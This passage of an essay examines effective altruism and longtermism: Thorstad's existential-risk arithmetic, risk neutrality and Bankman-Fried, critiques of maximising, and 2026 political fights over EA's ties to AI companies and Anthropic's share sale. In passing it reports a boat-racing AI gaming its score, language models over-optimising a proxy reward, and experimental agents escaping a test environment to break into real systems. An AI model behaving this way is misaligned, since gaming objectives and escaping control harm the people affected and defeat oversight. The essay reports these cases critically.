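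Longtermists can avoid the overshoot by accepting limits. MacAskill, for instance, has said that we shouldn't violate people's rights for the sake of the long term. Concern for the long term then becomes one strong reason among several, which makes longtermism safer but much less distinctive. There is also little sign that concern for the future makes ordinary people ruthless. In the study of 542 people, Syropoulos and colleagues found practically no correlation (0.01) between concern for future generations and willingness to harm some people for the greater good. But Torres could fairly answer that a single powerful person could do great harm by accepting the arithmetic without the limits.

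Crary's charge of neglect is easier to check against budgets. Effective altruist donors still spend heavily on malaria, including through Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell's programmes. The charge is stronger for individual careers, because a gifted researcher who moves into AI safety can't also spend those years on tuberculosis.

### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, the philosopher who has criticised the movement's tolerance of race science, grants longtermists their ethics and attacks their arithmetic. In Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, he starts from a simple model that Toby Ord devised. Every century of human life is worth the same amount, v, and every century brings the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

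v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. It raises our chance of getting through the century by fr. Getting through is worth v/r, which covers this century plus the same uncertain future as before. The project is therefore worth fr times v/r, or fv, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. Eliminating this century's risk would be worth one century.

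Great danger to humanity can weaken the case for longtermism, though people who warn of it usually think they are strengthening that case. If the danger continues, saving the world this century probably saves it only for a short while. Thorstad also modelled later centuries as more valuable than earlier ones. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth only half a century, but if value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries.

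He argues that longtermists who believe present risk is high can reach astronomical values only if they also accept what he calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall very low and stay there. The table shows his figures for the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
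|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Only the lower left corner resembles the longtermist's picture, and Thorstad doubts that we are in it. Some people expect humanity to grow wiser, but they rarely explain how this would cut the risk by that much. Others expect richer societies to spend more on safety, as some have done with pollution, but each country would prefer to let the others pay. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes this century at only about 1 in 10,000, out of a total risk of 1 in 6.

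In a later paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists often confuse the risk over a whole future with the risk in one period. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century would have to average about 1.4 in a million. A project that makes this century a little safer does very little to bring the average that low.

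Thorstad also posted *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* on the EA Forum. One reader listed ways the risk might fall towards zero, including defences against engineered diseases, settlements in space, and aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI, and pointed out that longtermists don't have to be sure of any of them. By Thorstad's table, a 10% chance of the best case would alone contribute 16 centuries. Another reader argued that survival is evidence of safety. Just as a sports team that wins far more games than expected was probably better than people thought, if humanity lasts another 79 centuries, its risk in the 80th is probably low.

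These are good objections to assuming a constant risk, but they don't establish astronomical value. Thorstad replied that the risk would have to fall quickly and keep falling, and that this needs an explanation. One reader also noted that if the world is fragile, our efforts may prevent a disaster, but the future we save will be short. A robust world will have a long future, but it probably didn't need saving. We therefore can't multiply the large effect from the fragile world by the long future from the robust one.

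*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another post on the Forum, treats the danger of extinction as a discount rate. The economist Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that future people won't exist. This isn't pure time preference, because he didn't value people less for living later. Yew-Kwang Ng, also an economist, thinks Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. Over 5,000 years, humanity's chance of survival is under 1% at Stern's rate and about 61% at a tenth of it. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average these chances, which gives about 31%. That is equivalent to a discount rate of about 0.024% a year, much nearer to Ng's rate than to Stern's. In the post's comments, the writer defended giving humanity a 5–10% chance of lasting for a very long time, but called this a subjective judgement.

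In a footnote to his first paper, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils. For AI safety, this is the paper's biggest gap. Many people who work on AI expect something of the kind. One reader argued that if the first superhuman AI doesn't wipe us out, a second would struggle to do so, because the first would be there to stop it. Whether to believe this depends on how AI develops, which can't be settled with growth models.

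### The case from present lives

None of this applies to a simpler case for AI safety, which counts only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 of those lives in expectation (8 billion × 0.0001). If that reduction cost $1 billion, each life saved would cost $1,250, less than a quarter of the $5,500 that GiveWell estimates it costs to save a life with mosquito nets.

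Shulman and Thornley argue that governments' standard cost-benefit analysis is also enough to justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Among the roughly 340 million US residents alone, the same cut in risk would save 34,000 lives in expectation. US agencies typically value preventing a death at $10 million or more, so the benefit would be at least $340 billion.

The calculation doesn't depend on δ, digital minds or anyone unborn, but it assumes that $1 billion would reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points, which nobody has measured. If the reduction were less than about 0.0023 points, spending the money on mosquito nets would save more lives. The money might even increase the risk, if safety research helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI illustrates that a funder may not know for years whether its money has made things safer. Longtermists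 also have to assume that the money reduces the risk, but they can accept a far smaller reduction because they multiply it by a far larger number of people.

Counting only present people also changes the answer to some questions about AI. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths. A one-year pause in its development would then lead to 6 million more deaths, and the pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.075 percentage points to make up for them. Those deaths would hardly affect a longtermist's decision. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. So people can support safety research without being longtermists, but they may disagree with longtermists about how long to delay advanced AI.

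An alignment researcher who fears for her own children is relying on the argument that AI threatens people alive today, even if she has never calculated the expected harm. She needs to believe that the danger could arrive within their lifetimes. If superhuman AI were 200 years away, people alive today would have little to fear from it, and she would need some concern for future generations to justify her job.

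### A community in a hurry

Because AI safety relies on near-term forecasts, it is also open to the opposite complaint, that its members live in a permanent emergency. In the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed describes a community sustained by urgency that it keeps reproducing. The forecasting that she and her colleagues studied in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* could reproduce that urgency, because the people most alarmed by the forecasts are the most likely to join the field and then make their own.

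AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers provides weak evidence of such a spiral. In early 2024, most of them did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues did. A newcomer who judged the mood by what others seemed to believe would have become more alarmed than those others were. But a strong spiral should also have shortened the researchers' own forecasts, and in this sample it apparently hadn't. AI has since improved so quickly that people could become alarmed just by using it.

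Ahmed also attributes much of the urgency to American hostility towards China and the fear that an authoritarian state will build artificial general intelligence first. This fear better explains why some people want to build AI quickly than why others want to stop. MIRI wants a halt everywhere, which someone who mainly wanted to beat China would be unlikely to ask for.

A movement can be guilty both of caring too much about the distant future and of being in too much of a hurry, because longtermism is about when the benefits arrive and urgency is about when we have to act. A parent who saves for 18 years to send a child to university will still run if the child steps into the road. Someone who thinks that AI could end humanity in 2030, and that humanity might otherwise last for millions of years, has strong reason to act quickly.

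If no great danger is expected soon, the same concern for the future can be a reason to wait. The economist Philip Trammell has argued that patient donors should often invest their money and give it away much later. At 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $131,500 in a century. A longtermist who expected no great danger before 2126 might therefore give almost nothing now, and a critic could accuse her of neglecting the present for a different reason.

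The forecast also affects what training people choose. To a student who expects advanced AI by 2030, a five-year doctorate seems too slow and a three-month fellowship seems sensible. If advanced AI doesn't arrive until 2045, the field will have a hastily trained assistant instead of someone who might have spent 15 years doing deeper work.

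## Maximising the good by calculation

A longtermist who invests her money for a century and a student who skips a doctorate because of a forecast are both letting a calculation shape their lives. Many critics think this habit is more fundamental to effective altruism than any belief about AI. In Current Affairs, Nathan Robinson recalls hearing a graduate student tell a law student not to become a public defender. The graduate student argued that somebody else would fill the post if she turned it down, so she would do more good by joining a corporate law firm and giving most of her salary to an anti-malaria charity. When she got angry, the graduate student concluded that she couldn't handle the logic. Alice Crary, in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021), objects to moral reasoning from the "point of view of the universe", detached from anyone's actual life, and thinks that talk of doing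 the "most good" is confused.

### Three commitments

These complaints cover three commitments that people often run together:

- **Maximising:** we should do as much good as possible, rather than a decent amount.
- **One scale:** we can compare all goods, so a fair trial and a child's life are both amounts of the same thing.
- **Risk neutrality:** we should choose whatever has the highest expected value, however likely it is to leave us with nothing. To find the expected value, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

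Someone can hold any of these views without the others. A donor who thinks health and liberty can't be compared may still look for the charity that does most for health. Another may measure everything in lives, give away a tenth of her income and feel no duty to do more. A third may want to save as many lives as possible but prefer saving 900 people for certain to a 1% chance of saving 100,000, even though the gamble would save 1,000 on average.

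Robinson endorses a dilemma posed by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. If effective altruists give up maximising, they are left with banalities such as "we should help others", and if they keep it, they have to accept utilitarianism's most repugnant conclusions. But there are many positions between these two. Someone who gives a tenth of her income, compares health charities by lives saved and refuses reckless gambles is doing something few people do, and it doesn't commit her to any repugnant conclusion.

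### Double or nothing

Risk neutrality leads to the strangest results. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything.

Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a risk-neutral player always has a reason to play again. After ten rounds the expected value is 1.02^10, or about 1.22 times the starting value. But a single loss ends the game, and the chance of winning ten times in a row is 0.51^10, or about 0.12%. The expected value is above the starting value only because that roughly 1-in-840 chance yields 1,024 Earths. After 100 rounds the expected value is more than seven times the starting value, but the chance that anything survives is less than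 one in 10^29.

Bankman-Fried said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. He added caveats, including that the second Earth must not be one that people would have settled anyway. When Cowen suggested that playing repeatedly would end in nonexistence, he replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Bankman-Fried had reasoned similarly about money. Gamblers and investors often use the Kelly criterion, a formula for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, that stake is 2% of your wealth. Elm Wealth (2022) quotes a Twitter thread from December 2020 in which Bankman-Fried imagined having $100,000 and a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times his stake. The Kelly stake was about $10,000. He said he would probably bet more like $50,000, because the value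 he got from money was "closer to linear", meaning that each extra dollar was worth almost as much to him as the last.

This view is defensible for a small donor. A second million dollars does much less for its owner than the first, so people are sensibly cautious with money they plan to spend on themselves. But a donor's extra $1,000 buys about as many mosquito nets whether she has already given $1,000 or $10,000, and if her investments fail, thousands of other donors will still be buying nets. The argument gets weaker as the donor gets bigger. According to the introduction to his interview with 80,000 Hours (2022), Bankman-Fried was by early 2022 the largest single source of money committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. Many of those projects would have nobody to replace him. In Cowen's game the whole world is at stake, so there are no other donors to make up for a loss.

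Effective altruists as a group don't share his enthusiasm. The 2024 EA Survey asked whether people endorsed being roughly risk-neutral, even if this made them more likely to have no impact. The average answer was neutral, and most answers were near the middle. Respondents were somewhat keener on supporting projects with a low probability of a high impact. Both questions are about the risk of achieving nothing, which is much easier to accept than the risk of destroying what already exists. A researcher who spends ten years on a vaccine that fails has risked achieving nothing, without endangering anyone else.

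### What Bankman-Fried's crimes can show

At his trial, his former deputy and girlfriend Caroline Ellison testified that he thought only maximising utility mattered, and that rules against lying and stealing didn't fit into that framework (Weiss, *Caroline Ellison's latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes*, 2023). The judge cited her account of his willingness to flip a coin that would either destroy the world or make it twice as good (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). His lawyer said that he made decisions "with math in his head", not malice in his heart. The prosecutor answered that he would therefore do it again if he thought the mathematics justified it (Axios, *It haunts me every day*, 2024).

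Other evidence suggests that Bankman-Fried's ethics mattered less. He once called the "ethics stuff" "mostly a front", according to Futurism. The appeals court that upheld his conviction in June 2026 found that he had used FTX as his "personal piggy bank", spending customers' money on real estate, political contributions and investments (Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). Ellison had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence when she testified, but her testimony fits what he had said in public.

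Even if he was sincere, risk neutrality doesn't explain the fraud. A risk-neutral trader who refused to steal could have lost only his own money and money that investors had knowingly risked. To take customers' deposits, he also had to believe that the rule against stealing didn't apply to him. Ellison contrasted him with other utilitarians on this point. Many of them defend firm rules against lying and theft, because people who feel free to break them usually misjudge the consequences.

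Bankman-Fried's crimes show that the movement's institutions failed to treat his attitude to risk as a warning, but one case can't show that effective altruists are more likely than other people to commit fraud. Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, quotes the 80,000 Hours interview of April 2022, in which the host and Bankman-Fried both argued that altruists should be close to risk-neutral. 80,000 Hours had presented him as a positive example, and withdrew that endorsement six days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Constantin also cites Vipul Naik's criticism that the movement pushes young people too hard to take risks such as starting companies. Constantin doesn't want to give up calculated risks altogether, and the collapse of FTX doesn't mean that altruists should.

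### Doubt about the model

Venkatesh Rao thinks the movement is good at expressing uncertainty within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. An effective altruist will readily say that she is 60% confident rather than 80%, but she is less likely to question what counts as valuable or as evidence in the model, or why she should be the one ranking the world's problems. Rao writes that "genuine pluralism begins where commensuration fails", that is, where we can't measure two goods on one scale. In his view, effective altruists treat such a failure as a problem to solve with better analysis, when it should make them stop relying on the analysis.

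David Thorstad's work on existential risk shows how much a model's structure can matter. By his figures, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century if the danger continues, but can be worth 160 centuries if the danger soon falls almost to zero. Even a careful range for the size of the risk would miss this 1,600-fold difference, which comes from the assumption about whether the danger continues.

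But Thorstad did this work at an institute with close ties to effective altruism, and members debated it on their own forum. Holden Karnofsky had also warned in 2011 against taking estimates of expected value literally. Suppose that charities typically do 1 unit of good per dollar, give or take 1. We have a solid estimate that one charity does 10 units, give or take 1, and a speculative estimate that another does 100, give or take 30. Combining each estimate with what we know about typical charities, using the standard formula for bell-shaped distributions, gives 5.5 units for the first charity and only 1.1 for the second, because the evidence for the second is much weaker.

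So members of the movement do question their models. Rao could answer that Thorstad and Karnofsky still measure everything on a single scale. Better estimates of malaria deaths won't address the law student's objection if she thinks that a defendant is owed a lawyer who is on his side. But she still has to choose a job, and governments have to divide their budgets between courts and hospitals. GiveWell publishes the weights it gives to saving lives and raising incomes, so outsiders can at least argue with them, whereas a foundation that follows its founder's instincts makes the same trade-offs without writing them down.

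### George, Jim and integrity

The advice to the law student closely resembles a case that the philosopher Bernard Williams invented half a century ago. In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist with small children and a deep objection to chemical weapons. George can have a job researching them. If he refuses, it will go to someone who would pursue the work with more zeal. In another case, Jim, a traveller, comes upon a captain who is about to have 20 innocent villagers shot. The captain offers to free 19 of them if Jim kills one himself.

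Utilitarians will normally say that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams objected to how they reach these answers, though he thought the one about Jim was probably right. He objected because their reasoning ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George has built his life partly around opposing such weapons, but utilitarians expect him to treat that conviction as one satisfaction among many and drop it as soon as somebody else's plans change the sum. Williams thought that a person who saw his deepest commitments this way would lose his integrity, meaning the unity between who he is and what he does.

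Elizabeth Ashford, another philosopher, has replied that any plausible morality asks us to set our projects aside in an emergency, and that emergencies are common in a world with so much extreme poverty. This reply is strong when the project is an opera subscription, but less convincing for George, whose project is a moral one. Robinson makes the same point against MacAskill, who argued that a person could take a lucrative job at a petrochemical company and donate the money, since a replacement would do the same harm. MacAskill called concentration camp guards "reprehensible", and Robinson can't see where MacAskill draws the line. MacAskill needs a principle about taking part in wrongdoing that doesn't depend on whether someone else would do it instead, which is close to what Williams was defending.

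### Reasons for moderation

Two months before FTX collapsed, Karnofsky made the most useful criticism of maximising, in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. He argued that if you maximise one thing, you sacrifice everything else to it, so you need to be sure you've picked the right thing. Effective altruists are maximising "good", which they can't define or measure reliably and often disagree about. Some think the future is better the more people it contains, and others think nearly the opposite. If both groups pursued their goals without limit, they would be enemies.

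Karnofsky also worried about honesty. If 80% of utilitarians in the movement concluded that utilitarianism supports keeping promises and 20% concluded that it doesn't, the movement would have an unusual number of untrustworthy people. The honest majority might then start to find honesty less worthwhile, so promoting a goal can end up harming it. Karnofsky thought that most effective altruists avoided these dangers because they were reasonable people with mixed values, whose writing was more extreme than their behaviour. One reader replied that social life already pushes members towards moderation, and that the movement also needs to remember why maximising matters. Karnofsky was less reassured after FTX collapsed.

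Uncertainty about morality gives even a committed maximiser a reason for restraint. In their book *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Toby Ord and Krister Bykvist treat moral theories rather like scientific hypotheses. Suppose you are 90% confident in a theory on which breaking a promise would do 1 unit of good, and 10% confident in one on which it would be a serious wrong, worth −20. Breaking the promise then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so you should keep it.

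But nobody knows how to compare a unit of one theory with a unit of another, so this brings back the problem of the single scale. The method can also make people less moderate. If 10^16 lives are at stake under a theory you find only 1% likely, that theory will outweigh all the others. Nick Bostrom has suggested imagining a parliament instead, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain, so that a theory can't win just because its stakes are enormous.

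Karnofsky took a similar approach to grants. Coefficient Giving has long practised what it calls worldview diversification, putting substantial money behind several plausible outlooks instead of giving everything to the one with the highest expected value. A strict maximiser who believed Bostrom's arithmetic wouldn't still be giving so much to GiveWell's programmes. The policy answers the charge of fanaticism fairly well, but it answers Rao less well because the funder still decides which worldviews get a share, and Robinson's socialism isn't one of them.

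### Maximising in AI safety

False precision is also a problem in AI safety. Two people who both put p(doom) at 10% may not agree on much, because one may mean human extinction by 2035 and the other a permanent loss of control by 2100. Forecasters can build a record on questions that are answered every few months, but a good record on elections or benchmark scores is weak evidence that they can predict human extinction.

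P(doom) is also the wrong number for deciding what to fund. A funder needs to know how much a project would change the risk, and someone could be sure the risk is 10% without having any idea how much a project would change it. Numbers are still better than words for some purposes. "A serious risk" could mean 1% to one official and 50% to another, and they might not notice that they disagree.

People can fear AI without sharing Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk, and the fear fits better with risk aversion. Anyone who would refuse Cowen's game has a strong reason to object when a company risks everyone's survival for enormous benefits. In the EA Survey, people who endorsed risk neutrality did tend to give AI a higher priority, but they were accepting a high chance that their own efforts would achieve nothing, not a high chance of catastrophe.

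Some AI safety researchers face almost the same dilemma as George. They join companies that build advanced AI because someone less careful would otherwise take the job. But George would have slowed the weapons research down, whereas a talented safety researcher may speed up the AI race by making her employer's products more useful.

Alignment researchers also have unusually good reasons to distrust maximising. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an AI system trained to play a boat-racing game. It earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it drove in circles, repeatedly hitting the same three targets. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. In 2022 three other OpenAI researchers studied language models trained to score well on an imperfect stand-in for human preferences. At first the models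 also improved on the measure the stand-in was meant to approximate. With further training, their scores on the stand-in kept rising while their scores on the real measure fell.

Karnofsky himself mentions the resemblance to AI alignment. A donor who maximises lives saved per dollar is also using a stand-in for what matters, but unlike the boat, she has friends, habits and laws that restrain her.

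Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a milder kind of AI system called a quantilizer. It picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions a person might ordinarily take, rather than taking the best action it can find. This makes no action more than ten times as likely as it would ordinarily be, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour. Karnofsky describes most effective altruists similarly, as people who take jobs with unusually valuable missions, work by means that society broadly accepts, and otherwise live as they would have anyway. But this approach limits harm only relative to ordinary behaviour. If AI companies are already racing recklessly, a system or a person that picks from the best tenth of what those companies normally do could still be dangerous.

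## Effective altruism as an accusation in the politics and business of AI

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, called for slower AI development after AI agents hacked into outside companies. President Trump replied that "the whole thing is a hoax", as Scribner reported, and his officials began attacking effective altruism by name. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) collects their remarks. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its research chief, Emil Michael, called the ideology "dangerous", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric".

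Other critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that effective altruists have grown too close to the AI companies to restrain them and may even have helped start the AI race. Both groups of critics cite the same financial and staff ties, many of which are real.

### "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump and used to be his AI czar, calls the groups pressing for tougher rules the "Doomer Industrial Complex". A memo making a similar case circulated in the White House that month. According to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, a Trump political adviser from outside the White House wrote it. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", and described the Amodeis' ties to Holden Karnofsky as "the Anthropic knot". The argument runs roughly as follows:

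1. Donors with EA ties pay for groups that work on AI safety and policy.
2. Those groups supply politicians with advisers, draft bills and open letters.
3. They use accidents and resignations at AI companies to spread alarm.
4. The public is worried about AI mainly because of these efforts.
5. So the demand to slow or regulate AI is artificial, and the government can ignore it.

The first two steps are well documented. In October 2023 Politico described a network of AI advisers in Washington with billionaire backing, much of it from Open Philanthropy. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) complained that the story had received too little attention and noted that many people in the network belonged to several linked groups. The next year the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers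 of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, quotes a critic who said the center had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy and had drafted the bill "in all but name". But California's governor vetoed the bill, which counts against the claim that the network controls the debate.

Critics also cite the movement's total spending. Compact's *Misanthropic altruism* says that six EA-aligned grantmakers gave $1.25 billion in 2025. But effective altruists fund malaria nets and animal welfare as well as AI work. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and training that year, and most of that pays for research rather than lobbying.

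### The Stanford Review's investigation

The most detailed case for the third step is Wang's (2026) *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Wang claims to have evidence of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into real systems. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, each introduced an AI bill in Congress. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies (1,300 by Wang's count) published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

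Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support, and Wang traces both to effective altruism. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's two leaders, joined the EA Forum in 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016, and was a director at the donor-advice group Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. The other leader, Steven Adler, donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group funded mainly by Anthropic. Wang also lists Encode's financial supporters.

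Hedley has an EA background, but several of the other links are weaker than they look. Wang mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, but the fund collapsed more than a year before Hedley's directorship began. Wang also says that Lieu and Obernolte accepted donations from Anthropic. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so donations attributed to a company come from its employees and its political action committee. Adler is also an odd ally for Anthropic. He told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

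Wang's method would also implicate the Stanford Review itself. Peter Thiel co-founded the newspaper as a student in 1987 and later became one of the Singularity Institute's most important early donors, but nobody would conclude from this that the Review belongs to a campaign to slow AI down. Almost any two organisations in Silicon Valley can be linked through a few acquaintances, jobs or donations, so we learn little from such links unless we know what somebody did because of them.

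The campaigners may well have prepared before July. Collecting more than 1,100 signatures within a week of an accident is easier with a draft ready. Campaigners of every kind wait for the right news; road safety groups, for instance, publicise crashes without causing them. Preparation would become manipulation if the organisers spread claims they didn't believe or hid from signers what they were signing.

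Ben Goertzel makes a similar charge about Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI companies were gambling with human survival. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) argues that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who chose his moment to go public with help from an EA network. If so, press reports of a programmer who suddenly became alarmed by his own work were misleading. But Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest, which is good evidence that he was sincere, and Goertzel himself accepts that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt.

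Many of these critics would benefit from lighter regulation. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in technology start-ups, including AI companies. Goertzel leads SingularityNET, which is trying to build artificial general intelligence. Sankar, who calls effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse", is an executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon. One Democratic donor who told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" had invested in an AI company. Opponents of strict AI rules have an organised campaign too. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political committee called Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million.

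### Too close to the companies

Timnit Gebru argued in 2022 that effective altruists were making AI more dangerous. In her Wired essay *Effective altruism is pushing a dangerous brand of AI safety*, she accused the movement of "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. Émile Torres, Connor Williams and others have since added the wealth of AI companies' employees to the argument. Put together, it has six steps:

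1. Effective altruists decided that AI was among the world's most important problems.
2. They gave money to companies that promised to build it safely, and took jobs there.
3. That money and talent helped the companies to build more powerful systems, and rivals hurried to match them.
4. The companies' success made many employees and early investors rich.
5. Much of this wealth will go to EA causes, including groups that are supposed to monitor the companies.
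6. So effective altruists have too much at stake to stop the companies, or even to judge them fairly.

The first two steps are on record. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Tallinn and Bankman-Fried invested in Anthropic. OpenAI has said it received about $130 million in donations as a nonprofit, so the grant made up almost a quarter of the total.

The strongest evidence for the third step is the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this technique, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers use its predictions to train the first model. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed it partly as alignment research, to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT helpful enough for ordinary people, and ChatGPT set off a commercial race.

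It is harder to know what would have happened without effective altruists. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Somebody would probably have built a popular chatbot anyway, though perhaps a year or two later. Gebru doesn't need to show that effective altruists caused the whole race. If they sped it up, they did so in the name of safety, and she thinks the systems they helped to build were already doing harm. (Her own research institute, DAIR, also depends on philanthropy, including from the Ford and MacArthur foundations.)

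The exchange of staff has continued. Joe Carlsmith, who led a research team at Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to work on the character of its models (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one EA conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the EA Forum, notes that the trust meant to keep Anthropic to its mission included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a former managing director of GiveWell.

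But a seat on the trust may not give effective altruists much control. After reading the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He thought the board looked good for ordinary corporate governance but not for AI safety.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) had predicted that the sale would bring "billions and billions of dollars" to effective altruism, because Anthropic is "basically an EA organization". In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) also objected to the sale making so many effective altruists and sympathisers rich.

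The possible gifts are enormous, but some are much more certain than others. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, drew on the company's filing and on estimates by the news site TechCrunch. Adjusted to the sale price, the figures are roughly these:

| Source | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company has contributed the shares, but it owns the fund and has announced no timetable for grants |
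| Employees' pledged shares | $20 billion | An estimate; many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | $46 billion | An estimate that depends on employees' pledges |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Not legally binding |

The Associated Press estimates that the pledges by Anthropic's seven co-founders are worth about $112 billion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each holds about 240 million shares, and they have promised to give away 80%. At $83 a share, that comes to the same amount (7 × 240 million × 0.8 × $83). But Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided who will get the money or when.

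Torres is probably right that effective altruism will receive billions, but it is a mistake to count everything that Anthropic, its founders and its employees give as EA money. Anthropic has already pledged $50 million to a fund for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and its first recipients included a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. At least one founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Many employees will also give to malaria charities, which have no role in overseeing AI companies.

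Even a tenth of the employees' gifts and the company's matching gifts could transform AI safety. It would give the field $6.6 billion, more than six times the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected its commitments to AI safety, security and training to exceed in 2026.

Torres objects to effective altruists having more money, whatever they do with it. Torres calls the movement a "dangerous cult" and says its leaders preach modesty but live in luxury, citing an $18.5 million manor house in Oxfordshire that the Centre for Effective Altruism's parent organisation bought to host events. The manor house is a fair example of careless spending, but the danger that donations will weaken oversight of AI doesn't depend on how effective altruists live. Torres also has a modest financial interest in the subject, since newsletter subscriptions cover some of Torres's bills.

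### Can effective altruists still oppose Anthropic?

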